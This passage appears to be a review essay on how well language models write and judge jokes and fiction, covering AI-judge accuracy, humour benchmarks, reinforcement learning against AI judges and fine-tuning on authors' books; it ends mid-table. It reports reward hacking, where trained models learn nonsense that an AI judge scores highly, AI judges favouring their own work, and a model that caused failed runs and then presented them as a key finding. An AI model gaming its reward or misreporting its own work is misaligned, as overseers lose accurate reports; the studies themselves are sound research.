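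Ordinary readers probably also reward ease of reading more than experts do. The psychologist Cameron Jones, who was not involved in *Bot or not*, told Il Foglio that models learn to be a sort of "average, inoffensive and accommodating individual" who appeals to almost everyone. A story by such an author may do well with people who read it once for enjoyment, but an expert who has read hundreds of similar stories is more likely to find it bland.

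Amabile's method relies on judges who know the field, which makes sense for a literary prize but less obviously for a bedtime story. Using more raters and hiding authorship would make the experts' and ordinary readers' average scores more accurate, but it would not remove the difference between them. A model can therefore score higher than human writers on some short fiction by one fair measure and lower by another.

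## Whether models can tell good work from bad

Human readers are slow and expensive judges, so developers would like models to judge jokes and stories as well as write them. A model that rarely wrote a good joke could still write fifty and keep the best, but only if it could tell which were better. Developers could also train such a model using its own verdicts as the reward.

The main explanations for the gap lead to different expectations about whether models can tell good work from bad. If the problem is that creative work has no answer key, a good AI judge would largely make up for it. If preference training has only made good jokes rarer, such a judge could still find them among a model's outputs. If models lack the experience to write well, they would presumably lack the experience to judge well too, so an accurate AI judge would count against that explanation. If AI judges are poor,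 the leaderboards that rely on them are poor evidence of which models write well.

### How accurate a judge needs to be

Researchers usually test a judge by showing it pairs of texts and counting how often it picks the one that people preferred. If quality and the judge's scores both follow bell curves, a judge that is right about a random pair with probability $p$ gives scores that correlate with true quality at

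$$r = \sin\left(\pi\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

When this judge picks one text from many, its pick beats the average candidate by $r$ times as much as a perfect judge's pick would. With 50 candidates, a perfect judge's pick is about 2.25 standard deviations better than average.

| Chance of being right about a pair | Correlation with quality | Lead of the best of 50 (standard deviations) | Share of candidates that a text this good would beat |
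|---|---|---|---|
| 52.7% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 58% |
| 53.9% | 0.12 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 64% | 0.43 | 0.96 | 83% |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.69 | 95% |
| 81.8% | 0.84 | 1.89 | 97% |
| 100% | 1 | 2.25 | 99% |

A judge that is right 54% of the time is therefore nearly useless for selection, while one that is right 77% of the time provides three quarters of the possible gain. These figures overstate how well most real judges would select, because researchers tend to test judges on pairs in which one text is clearly better. Many of the fifty jokes that one model writes about one headline will be about equally good.

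### Pairs without obvious mistakes

A judge can do well on many tests by spotting errors, since people usually prefer the answer with correct facts and grammar. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that shortcut in *Beyond Correctness*. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, comes from ByteDance and an open-source research group and has 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese ones.

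Two creative writing instructors drafted tasks in 51 categories, from poems to meeting minutes, and twenty models wrote five answers to each task. A filter discarded the roughly 15% of answers that contained serious grammatical errors or factual mistakes, or that ignored the instructions. Trained raters then scored the rest from 0 to 3, with 2 for competent but predictable writing and 3 for writing creative enough to publish. The test included a pair of answers if at least two of three raters favoured the same answer, the scores were at least one point apart, and the lengths were not very different.

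The agreement rule excludes little apart from ties, because when three people each have to favour one of two texts, at least two always agree. The one-point gap probably does more to make the preferences reliable. The matching for length is also loose, because the preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones.

Four standard reward models picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, and fourteen general language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. All of these models are now old, and some did much better than average. ByteDance's own Doubao-1.5-Pro picked the preferred text in 68.7% of the English pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 65.7%.

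OpenAI's o3, which had easily beaten non-experts at matching captions to cartoons, judged 48.1% of the English pairs correctly and 42.0% of the Chinese ones. With 600 pairs, 42% is too far below half to be chance. o3 must have had fairly consistent preferences that differed from the raters', since always choosing the text it rejected would have scored 58%.

The table gives results for five of the eight genres in English. The two models on the right are reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose.

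| Genre | Average of the 14 AI judges (%) | RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (%) | RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 65 | 64.0 | 92.0 |
| Functional documents | 62 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| Fiction | 53 | 58.6 | 89.6 |
| Humour | 49 | 59.0 | 72.9 |
| Scripts | 32 | 52.2 | 85.9 |

AI judges were fairly good at choosing between functional documents, such as CVs and product manuals, but did no better than chance at choosing between funny texts. This is consistent with the idea that models judge best where good work follows known rules, although the poetry result is not.

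Some genres have too few pairs to support conclusions. The English poetry scores move in steps of 4 points, so that genre probably has about 25 pairs. Scripts appear to have about 23, judging by their scores, and Chinese poetry appears to have only 11. One reward model's 18.2% on Chinese poetry, which Ying and colleagues call a catastrophic failure, is probably 2 right out of 11. Random guessing would do that badly or worse about 3% of the time. Their results include more than three hundred single-genre scores, so a few very low ones would turn up by chance.

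The result on the scripts is harder to dismiss, because 13 of the 14 AI judges scored below 50%. But with such a small set, every judge can go wrong for the same reason, for instance if the raters happened to prefer the plainer script in most pairs and the models preferred the more elaborate one.

### One model at 81.8%

Ying and colleagues report that reward models which reason before choosing reach 81.8%, and they conclude that judging creative work may require explicit reasoning. Only one of the three such models in the study, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached that score, and only in English. It scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two scored between 50% and 63% across the two languages. In English, the better of them matched an ordinary reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, at about 62.5%.

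Reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because one of the weaker models is the same size as the best one, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, and also reasons before it chooses. Among the AI judges, those that reasoned at length did no better than the others. Something else about RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B must have helped, perhaps the examples it learned from, but the study doesn't identify it. Still, this small model could predict about four in five of the English preferences, so inconsistent taste among the raters can't explain all of the other judges' failures.

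The 52.7% for ordinary reward models is also unreliable. Two of the four, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the other. They come from different developers and one is nearly four times the size of the other, so this is almost certainly a copying error. The average includes both sets of scores, and if the true English average for one of the models were 65% instead of 46.8%, the overall figure would rise to 55%. AceMath was also built for mathematics, so there is no reason to expect it to judge fiction well.

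Ying and colleagues contrast the 52.7% with the 95% that reward models reach on objective tasks, and attribute the 42-point gap to the removal of errors from the pairs. But the 95% comes from RewardBench, which uses different questions. To show that errors explain the gap, researchers would have to test the same reward models on pairs from the same genres with the errors left in.

### Ten cards and one player

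Newer models did poorly at predicting individual people's sense of humour. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) used records from an online version of Cards Against Humanity, in which a player sees a sentence with a blank and picks the funniest of ten cards to fill it. Five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4) each played 4,947 of these rounds twice, with the cards in a different order the second time.

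The models chose the player's card between 13% and 18% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A much simpler rule, which ignored the sentence and chose whichever card had won most often in other rounds, was right 19.1% of the time. A small machine-learning program that also considered the sentence and the cards' topics was right 19.8% of the time.

These low figures might be close to the best possible, because each round has only one player's choice and nobody knows how often a second player would have agreed. Suppose 25% of players would pick the most popular card and the rest would divide evenly among the other nine. A perfect judge of popular taste would be right 25% of the time, but two players would pick the same card only 12.5% of the time. A model that was right 18% of the time would then predict a player's choice better than another player's pick would. With *New Yorker* captions,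 a cartoon editor scored 94%, which showed that an expert could do far better than the models, but there is no such figure for the card game.

The popularity rule shows that the ceiling is above 19%, so the models missed something learnable. But the rule was based on choices from more than 84,000 earlier rounds, none of which the models had seen. A comedian new to the game might also underestimate how often its players choose certain cards. And the models had to answer immediately, without working through the options.

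Noise in the players' choices less easily explains the agreement between models. Depending on the pair, two models picked the same card between 21% and 45% of the time, always more often than any model matched the players. Fettach and colleagues found that some models favoured certain positions in the list, with DeepSeek often picking the third card and Grok the last. These preferences can't have produced the agreement, because the researchers compared choices from rounds in which the cards were in different orders.

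Shared preferences are a better explanation. Four of the models chose cards about bodily functions 31% to 40% of the time, compared with 21% for the players. They also chose more sexual cards than the players did. The fifth model, GPT-5.2, chose few sexual cards and favoured random objects. All five chose cards about politics and identity much less often than the players. Fettach and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models avoid those topics, which is plausible but doesn't explain why four of the models chose so many cards about bodily functions.

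When models agree with one another but not with people, it is hard to improve an AI judge by adding more models. A panel of five would average out each model's random errors but keep the taste they share.

### Fifty jokes and a learned judge

Tikhonov and Ivanov argue that models can already write good jokes and that the bottleneck is choosing among them. Their system, which tied for first place in English and Chinese in the MWAHAHA joke-writing contest, had GPT-5 and two versions of Claude write 50 jokes for each item. It removed any that broke the rules or nearly repeated another, and a specially built judge chose from the rest.

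To build the judge, the researchers showed a language model pairs of jokes that people had compared and asked it to briefly describe how the jokes in each pair differed. They grouped thousands of these descriptions into 17 qualities, such as having a clear punchline, avoiding clichés and using few words. For any two jokes, the language model estimates which one has more of each quality, and a simple formula weighs the 17 estimates to predict which joke people will prefer. The weights come from human choices, so the method can produce a different judge for each audience.

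Tikhonov and Ivanov trained and tested the judge on the preferences of three audiences: votes from Reddit, choices by paid raters, and 2,543 comparisons by visitors to their website, Humor Arena. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each judge got right.

| Judge trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on paid raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83 | 52 | 51 |
| Paid raters | 72 | 64 | 66 |
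| Humor Arena | 61 | 61 | 77 |

A judge trained on Reddit votes predicted Reddit well, but its accuracy was close to chance on other audiences. It may have learned a taste peculiar to Reddit, or features that win votes there without making a joke funnier. The judge trained on paid raters was more useful, since it predicted both other audiences better than it predicted the paid raters. The paid raters' choices were probably less consistent, which would limit how accurately any judge could predict them.

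For the contest, Tikhonov and Ivanov hoped to learn from the votes in the practice round, but the organisers' procedure didn't allow it. They used the Humor Arena judge instead, for Spanish and Chinese as well as English. That judge had been right 61% of the time on each unfamiliar audience. At that accuracy, choosing from 50 jokes gives only about a third of the gain a perfect judge would give.

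The contest results give little sign that even this gain was real. In English, the system was rated 40 points below the organisers' simple baseline, which corresponds to winning about 44% of votes against it. It was rated 49 points below the baseline in Spanish and 28 points above it in Chinese. These differences are small, and the two systems officially tied in English and Chinese. The bottleneck claim could still be right, because a better judge might have found much funnier jokes among the same candidates. The clearest test would be to let voters compare the chosen jokes with ones picked at random from the same fifty, but Tikhonov and Ivanov report no such comparison.

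#### Why a plain AI judge scored below half

For comparison, Tikhonov and Ivanov simply asked a language model which of two jokes was better. It agreed with people on 41% of the Reddit pairs, 37% of the Humor Arena pairs and 32% of the paid raters' pairs. Random guessing would have scored 50%, and the paper doesn't explain why the model did so much worse.

It would be odd if the model really had the opposite taste to people, although o3 seems to have had on some Chinese texts. Reversing the model's choices would then have predicted the paid raters' choices correctly 68% of the time, more often than the specially trained judge did.

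Ties are a more likely cause. If the model called 36% of the pairs equal and guessed at the rest, it would score 32% if the researchers counted every tie as a mistake. AI judges do often call jokes equal; in *HumorRank*, an early set of instructions produced ties in about 62% of comparisons. The three low scores are therefore weak evidence that plain AI judges do worse than chance. Other tests have found such judges slightly above chance on jokes, including the three models that ordered human jokes correctly 51% to 54% of the time.

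### What a few thousand human choices can teach

GPT-4o, an older model, learned to judge captions about as well as experts after a modest amount of training. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* tested whether it could tell a *New Yorker* contest's top ten captions from those ranked around 1000th. With instructions alone, it was right 67.3% of the time. After training on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons, it was right 82.4% of the time on 100 other cartoons.

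The researchers first tried several cheaper remedies:

- They found mistakes in 23.5% of the written descriptions that GPT-4o relied on to "see" the cartoons. Correcting them raised accuracy from 70% to 73%.
- They added explanations of each caption by a reasoning model, o1-preview, which raised it to 76%. Explanations by GPT-4o itself lowered it to 71%.
- They told the model to judge as a particular sort of reader, such as a literature student or the magazine's former cartoon editor. The best of nine roles, a female lawyer, added 3 points on a sample of 200 pairs, which is well within the range of chance.

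GPT-4o could apparently explain a joke, or at least use a good explanation of one, even when it couldn't predict what this audience would prefer. Giving it examples of the audience's choices helped, but describing the audience hardly did.

The table compares the trained model with five experts, including cartoonists and editors. Each of the harder pairs has one caption ranked in the thirties and one ranked just above 300th.

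| Judge | Top captions against rank 1000 (%) | Harder pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with instructions only | 67.3 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o after training | 82.4 | 63.2 |
| Average expert | 78 | 61.6 |
| Best expert | 85.3 | 68 |
| Majority vote of the experts | 84 | 66 |

The experts judged only 50 pairs of each kind, so the trained model's lead over the average expert could be chance. Their version of the easier task also differed slightly, because they always saw the winning caption instead of one from the top ten. But a few points either way would still leave the model roughly at expert level, which is a large improvement for an older OpenAI model.

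The result counts against the view that judging humour requires experience outside language, because GPT-4o gained no life experience from the training. But it learned the taste of one magazine's readers, who had already supplied millions of ratings, and Tikhonov and Ivanov found that such learning may not transfer to another audience. Similar training doesn't always work as well, either. Vural and colleagues' specialised model reached only 62.6% on top-ten pairs from the same contest.

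Developers who want a general judge of humour may therefore need choices from many audiences. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* argues for collecting them systematically, and notes that most creative fields have nothing like the *New Yorker* ratings.

### Rankings that stay the same

An unreliable judge can still produce a dependable ranking of models, because its errors on single jokes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. *HumorRank* describes a tournament in which nine models wrote jokes for 300 headlines and 400 other prompts. Llama 3.3 70B judged every pair of jokes for each prompt and had to identify the winner's comic mechanism and the loser's faults. Qwen 2.5 72B then judged the same 25,200 pairs.

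The two judges chose the same winner in 82.9% of the pairs and ranked the nine models almost identically. They disagreed about the order of only two of the 36 possible pairings of models, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Both judges ranked GPT-5 first and the small Qwen 2.5 7B last.

Agreement between two AI judges doesn't show that people would agree with them, as the card game demonstrates. The researchers therefore had three people judge 90 pairs of jokes, and made the task hard by choosing pairs in which both jokes were reasonable attempts. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.42 among the people and 0.43 when the Llama judge was added. On these pairs, at least, the AI judge agreed with the people about as much as another person would. Three people are a small sample, but this is better evidence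 for AI judges than stable rankings alone.

How a model is asked to judge jokes matters a great deal. Before settling on pairwise comparisons, the researchers asked Llama to score each joke, with poor results. On a scale from 0 to 100, a joke of more than 160 words about body wipes scored 87, while a tighter one about experts "weighing in" on a scale scored 62. When the model had to add up marks for four qualities, 88.5% of jokes scored exactly 70, and for 30.8% of headlines every joke got the same score. On a scale from 1 to 20, 82.7% of the scores still fell between 13 and 16.

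Some other attempts to replace human judges have worked poorly. On the Creativity Benchmark, a test of marketing ideas, AI judges agreed only weakly with marketing professionals. The researcher Christoph Heilig found that GPT-5 models gave high ratings to nonsense prose. This is more worrying than random error because a system searching for the highest-rated text would tend to find nonsense.

### Preferring one's own work

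AI judges may also favour their own writing. In a pilot for *HumorRank*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged all nine models' jokes for five headlines. Each chose its own joke in 87.5% of the comparisons that included one, and each ranked itself first. The researchers rejected both as judges.

These figures need a comparison, however, because a model that writes the funniest jokes should choose its own most of the time. Llama provides a rough one, since it was both a judge and one of the nine contestants, and it ranked its own jokes eighth.

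| Model | How often it chose its own joke | How often the Llama judge chose its joke |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT OSS 120B | about 75% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 57.5% | 45.0% |

GPT-5 rated its own jokes hardly higher than Llama did, so its high figure is little evidence of bias. Gemini rated its own jokes 25 points higher than Llama did. It judged only 40 comparisons that included its own jokes, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. Llama's figures come from 300 headlines, while the other judges' figures come from five or ten, and Llama may have its own biases, such as favouring GPT-5's style.

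Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater ability did not reduce the models' bias towards their own work and could make it worse.

A model also misjudged its own work in tests at the research group Epoch AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models real tasks from their work at Epoch. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, and found that none met Epoch's standard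 for its employees.

Epoch's tasks involved research and charts, not jokes, but they show that a very capable current model can still misjudge the quality of its own work. When AI models act as judges, favouring their own work does more harm in some uses than in others. A model that gives every text in its own style an extra point will rank itself too high against people and other models. If it is choosing among fifty of its own jokes, they all get the extra point and the choice doesn't change. The bias would distort that choice only if the model gave the most extra points to its most typical jokes.

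## What happens when a suspected cause is removed

Researchers have tried giving models what they supposedly lack, which tests the explanations more directly than comparing finished models does. If the main problem is the lack of an answer key, training against a good substitute should make a model's jokes funnier. If preference training has narrowed the output, restoring variety should give a writer better answers to choose from. If the fault lies in habits picked up late in training, new examples to imitate should help. If good writing requires a life and an audience, none of these changes should help much.

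When the same kind of AI rewards a model in training and scores it in the test, a higher score may only mean that the model has learned to produce what that kind of AI scores highly.

### An AI judge as the answer key

A developer without an answer key can write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have an AI judge mark every attempt against it. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model partly this way and had the model mark its own answers for qualities such as clarity and engagement.

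*Writing-Zero* (2025) applies AI marking to tasks that have no checkable answer. One of its scales, from 1 to 10, measures how well an answer follows instructions. An answer that fully complies gets 9 or 10, while one that gives a single example when the user asked for three gets 6 to 8. Other scales cover usefulness, relevance and harmlessness. An AI judge can probably mark these qualities fairly consistently because they are the more objective parts of a writing task, but a dull story could get full marks on all of them.

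A rubric can also include humour and originality, but then the judge has to recognise them. In *Generating the funniest joke with RL (according to GPT-4.1)*, a 2025 LessWrong post, the user agg had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, write jokes for GPT-4.1 to score. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring kinds of joke more probable. At first GPT-4.1 rated only each joke's funniness, from 1 to 5, and Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. After agg added originality to the criteria, the scores rose steadily, but the jokes turned into strings of absurdities, often with a "bonus joke" at the end. One involving a tiny alien spaceship got 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality.

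Agg tried again with a simpler instruction, to rate funniness but take originality into account. The scores rose again, and the best jokes reached 9 out of 10. The final winner began with a cat and a laser pointer, then added wizardry, a "Realm of Snacks", mice forming a union and an accidental LinkedIn message. Agg concluded that Qwen had learned "the sort of garbage that GPT-4.1 likes".

One person's reaction is weak evidence, and a better judge might have led to better jokes. A reader of the post asked Claude to rate the winning joke, and Claude gave it 6 out of 10. When the reader explained that some of the jokes would be bad and asked for complete honesty, Claude gave it 3, with sensible criticisms. Another reader tried something similar and still got a 7. A third rewarded Qwen for unfunny jokes instead, and thought the result was funnier than the jokes in the post.

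*OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* describes a loose repeat of the experiment, in which the reward was a score for humour multiplied by a score for relevance to a set topic. The jokes looked quite different from the original ones, so the judge and its instructions seem to heavily influence what a model learns to write in this kind of training.

### A judge trained on human ratings

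Lange (2026), in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, trained a judge on people's ratings of *New Yorker* captions, whereas GPT-4.1 had no special training in judging humour. Lange first trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, to imitate highly rated human captions, then rewarded it for captions that the judge scored highly and for wording that was surprising but still relevant to the cartoon.

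Forty-six people ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons. One caption was by a person, one by the model that had only learned to imitate, and one by the model after the reward training. The human caption came first 66% of the time, the imitating model's 19% and the reward-trained model's 15%. When Lange compared the two models with each other, people ranked the imitating one higher 51.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split.

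Lange traced the failure to the judge. The training procedure worked with a toy reward for captions above a minimum length, which the model quickly learned to satisfy. When the humour judge supplied the reward and each step made only small adjustments to the model, the model hardly changed. In one set of repeats, more than 70% of its captions were identical to what it would have written before training. With adjustments a hundred times larger, the judge's average score rose from 0.85 to 1.09, but the model gave the same output for all 44 test cartoons. Outputs from such runs included "myth myth myth" and "Looks more like an miracle than an miracle".

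The judge had been trained only on properly written captions, so it had seen no examples of nonsense marked as unfunny. Lange added nonsense captions with a score of zero to its training data. The judge learned to recognise those examples almost perfectly, but it became 19 points less accurate on human captions, and some nonsense still outscored real jokes.

A second task shows more clearly what this kind of judge was missing. The model changed one word of a news headline to make it funny, people rated the edited headlines from 0 to 3, and another judge learned from their ratings.

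| Edited headline | People's rating | Judge's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rican migration could shape "tree politics" (originally "Florida politics") | 0.4 | 2.94 |
| Donald Trump presses a red button and a butler brings him a comb (originally a Coke) | 2.6 | 0.23 |

Both edits are unexpected, but only the comb gives the reader something to work out, which is that the joke is about Trump's hair. In incongruity theory's terms, the judge rewarded incongruity whether or not anything resolved it. The models had the same problem, as they had learned the hair joke from their training examples and used it almost anywhere, even changing "major terrorist attack" to "major terrorist toupee".

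Lange concludes that reliable humour needs world knowledge, cultural grounding and reasoning about why something is funny. A more accurate judge would be a simpler remedy, and the experiment doesn't rule it out. Lange's judge worked from written descriptions of the cartoons and was right about roughly 65% of caption pairs. GPT-4o had reached 82% after training on captions, though on different pairs. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, using a 65%-accurate judge only to choose among finished captions would still give nearly half of the possible gain. When Lange's judge was used as a reward for repeated training, people could detect no gain.

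### A word game that a program can mark

Another approach is to train on a related task with checkable answers instead of judging humour. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, used a simplified version of the word game Codenames. One player sees a board of words divided into targets and non-targets, and gives a one-word clue that should lead a teammate to the targets. "Platform", for example, could connect "chair", "altar" and "stage". A good clue requires an unusual association, but its success can be checked by counting the targets the teammate finds.

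Gemini 2.5 Flash played the teammate when a model practised giving clues. If $T$ is the set of targets, $N$ the non-targets and $G$ the guesses, the reward was

$$r = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|} - \frac{|N \cap G|}{|N|} - \frac{|G \setminus (T \cup N)|}{|G|}$$

The last term penalises guesses that aren't on the board. If there are four targets and three non-targets, and the teammate guesses three targets and one non-target, the reward is 0.75 − 0.33 = 0.42. The models also practised guessing from ready-made clues.

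Deshpande and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on other tasks. The table shows some results for the largest, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Before | After | How it was marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a *New Yorker* caption to its cartoon (%) | 57.1 | 59.6 | Answer key |
| Find a word that connects three others (%) | 34.3 | 35.1 | Answer key |
| Sort 16 words into four groups (% of groups) | 67.9 | 65.2 | Answer key |
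| Creativity of five-sentence stories | 2.67 | 2.86 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Creativity of 1,000-word stories (out of 100) | 48.2 | 48.8 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 2024 maths exam (%) | 80.0 | 66.7 | Answer key |

The model improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity. If the measures were independent coin tosses, 20 or more would come up heads about once in 4,000 tries. They aren't independent, since four of them describe the same short stories, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be pure luck. But the gains were small, no person rated the stories, and the caption task tested matching, not writing or ranking.

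The gains may not come from word association. Deshpande and colleagues did not compare their training with training on other tasks that have checkable answers, and the trained model also wrote longer reasoning before it answered. The longer reasoning lowered its score on the word-sorting puzzle, which closely resembles Codenames, because the model more often broke the rule that each word belongs to one group. The drop on the maths exam was only four questions out of 30.

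After Codenames training, the two smaller models used fewer distinct words when they made repeated lists of unrelated words. The share of distinct words fell from 20% to 10% in the smallest model and from 16% to 11% in the middle one. Codenames training involves no human preferences, so preference training can't be the only thing that narrows output.

### Asking for several answers at once

If a trained model can still produce many jokes but keeps repeating the most likely one, a different request might bring out the others. Zhang and colleagues, who measured raters' preference for familiar text, call their version of this Verbalized Sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of a single joke. The user or a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

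In the earlier example with three coffee jokes, training raised the chance that two people get the same joke from 38% to 64%. If the model could state its original probabilities accurately, this method would return the chance to 38% without retraining. Zhang and colleagues found that creative writing answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied with the method as with ordinary prompting. More capable models tended to benefit more.

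Much of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling may come from asking for a list rather than from asking for probabilities. A list lets a model see what it has already written and avoid repeating it. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a plain request for a list, on simple questions that have many valid answers. With up to 50 answers allowed, GPT-4o gave 90% of the valid answers with the plain request and 69% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. A small Llama model gave 89% and 79%. These were not creative tasks, though, and Verbalized Sampling could do better on jokes.

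Greater variety helps only someone who reads all five jokes and picks one, because it doesn't make a typical joke funnier. That reader still has to recognise the best joke, and the system that chose from 50 jokes in MWAHAHA had difficulty doing this.

Developers can also reward variety in training. Deshpande and colleagues mention a method, CrPO, which uses human judgements of creativity and optimises for novelty, diversity and surprise. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes another, MoDA, which trains a model with special markers that steer it towards different kinds of answer. According to the same paper, most evaluations measure either variety or quality, but not both. This is a serious weakness, because a model can become more varied by writing more bad jokes.

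*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to check for a loss of variety during training by tracking the randomness of the answers, the share of distinct phrases and the spread of rewards. If all three fall together, the model is collapsing, much as Lange's model did when it gave every cartoon the same caption.

### One author's complete works

The largest improvement that people have confirmed came from changing the examples a model imitates. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with writers trained in leading American creative writing programmes. Both followed detailed instructions about content to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood.

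In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, plus some examples. In the second, the researchers gave GPT-4o extra training on everything a particular author had published, and did this for 30 of the authors. Readers then saw one human and one AI passage without knowing which was which, and chose the one that was better written or closer to the author's style. The expert readers were 28 of the trained writers, who never judged their own passages. The other 516 readers were college-educated members of the public. Together, the two groups made 10,920 judgements.

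Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 favours the AI passages and one below 1 favours the human ones, but the numbers make the preferences look stronger than they were. The ratio divides the odds that readers chose the AI passage by the odds that they chose the human one. One passage wins exactly when the other loses, so if readers chose the AI passage with probability $p$,

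$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers chose the AI passage about 74% of the time, almost three times as often as the human one. The table gives both the odds ratios and the percentages. The percentages for prompting come from this formula. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the percentages for extra training, which agree with the formula.

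| Readers | Question | Prompting: odds ratio | Prompting: AI chosen | Extra training: odds ratio | Extra training: AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts | Better written | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Public | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Public | Better written | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

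With prompting alone, the experts strongly preferred the human passages, while the public slightly preferred the AI's. Ismayilzada and colleagues found the same split with short stories. After the extra training, both groups preferred the AI passages. The experts' preference on quality was modest (confidence interval about 52% to 63%), but well above the 27% seen with prompting alone.

The extra training seems to have removed habits that experts disliked. The detection program Pangram classified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3% of those from the specially trained models. Before the extra training, experts were less likely to choose passages that Pangram rated as more AI-like, but this link largely disappeared afterwards. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link, so the experts must mostly have been reacting to other things.

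These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are inherently unable to write well. GPT-4o gained no life experience from the training, yet experts went from rejecting its prose to slightly preferring it. One could reply that the model borrowed the novelists' experience. The study can't settle this because it tested imitation rather than the creation of a new voice. The human writers were also imitating someone else, so they may not have been at their best.

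The results fit the view that the later stages of training give models a bland style, but they don't show that preference training in particular is the cause. The extra training weakened the chatbot's usual style and taught the model a great author's style at the same time. Testing a base model with the same instructions but without the extra training on books would help separate the two effects.

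Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The median is about 0.3% of what the writers in the study would charge for a manuscript of that length, although it excludes the human work of turning raw passages into a coherent novel. Training on more of an author's text didn't clearly improve the imitation. The passages were very short, so the study doesn't show that such a model could sustain a plot.

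### Jokes chosen by an AI judge

*HumorGen* applied a similar idea to jokes, but with machine-written examples. Kimi K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts while playing six comic characters, such as a cynic, an absurdist and a neurotic overthinker. Llama 3.3 70B compared the jokes in pairs, and the ten it ranked highest for each prompt became training examples for a 7-billion-parameter model.

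This small model came third out of 15 on 400 new prompts, with a rating of 1128. It finished ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (1059) and two larger open models, GPT-OSS-120B (1048) and Qwen3-32B (990). Its lead over Gemini corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons, but Gemini was ahead on a separate set of 50 news headlines.

AI judges produced these rankings, and the main judge was the same Llama model that had chosen the training jokes. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, produced a similar ranking, but it belongs to the same family as the small model and one of the models that wrote the training jokes, so it isn't a fully independent check.

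Only three people judged the 60 pairs in the human evaluation, which had five pairs for each question, such as whether the small model was funnier than GPT-OSS-120B. Llama agreed with the majority of the three on 58.3% of the pairs. The paper calls this well above chance, but a judge guessing at random would do at least as well about 12% of the time.

One example gives a reason to doubt Llama's choices. For a headline about Denzel Washington no longer watching films, Llama ranked a short joke 23rd out of 24. Its punchline was "proving even he's tired of seeing Denzel Washington on a screen". The top joke had him whispering plot spoilers to his Oscar "until the statue begs for a projector", then moved on to a jealous television. Many people would probably prefer the short one. Llama labelled 85% of winning jokes as absurd, which is similar to GPT-4.1's high marks for alien spaceships.

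The project also tested whether training on preferences adds anything once a model has learned from good examples. The researchers trained the small model on 6,000 pairs of jokes, each containing one joke that Llama had ranked near the top and one it had ranked near the bottom. The small model's rating was almost unchanged, at 1124. A second method, which used the rankings of all 24 jokes, lowered the rating to 1071. Lange, using a judge trained on human ratings, had also found that preference training brought no gain beyond imitation.

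Human-written examples aren't always better. When the researchers trained the small model further on 998 jokes by the comedian Shaun Eli, its rating fell from 1084 to 653, giving it an expected win rate of only about 8% against its earlier version. They attribute the drop to the difference between live stand-up and written jokes. But the new model's output was mostly riddles, such as why a non-alcoholic spirit joined the gym, which hardly sound like stand-up. An AI judge made the comparisons, so it is unclear whether people would have seen such a large drop.

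### The experiments compared

| Intervention | Explanation tested | Result | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
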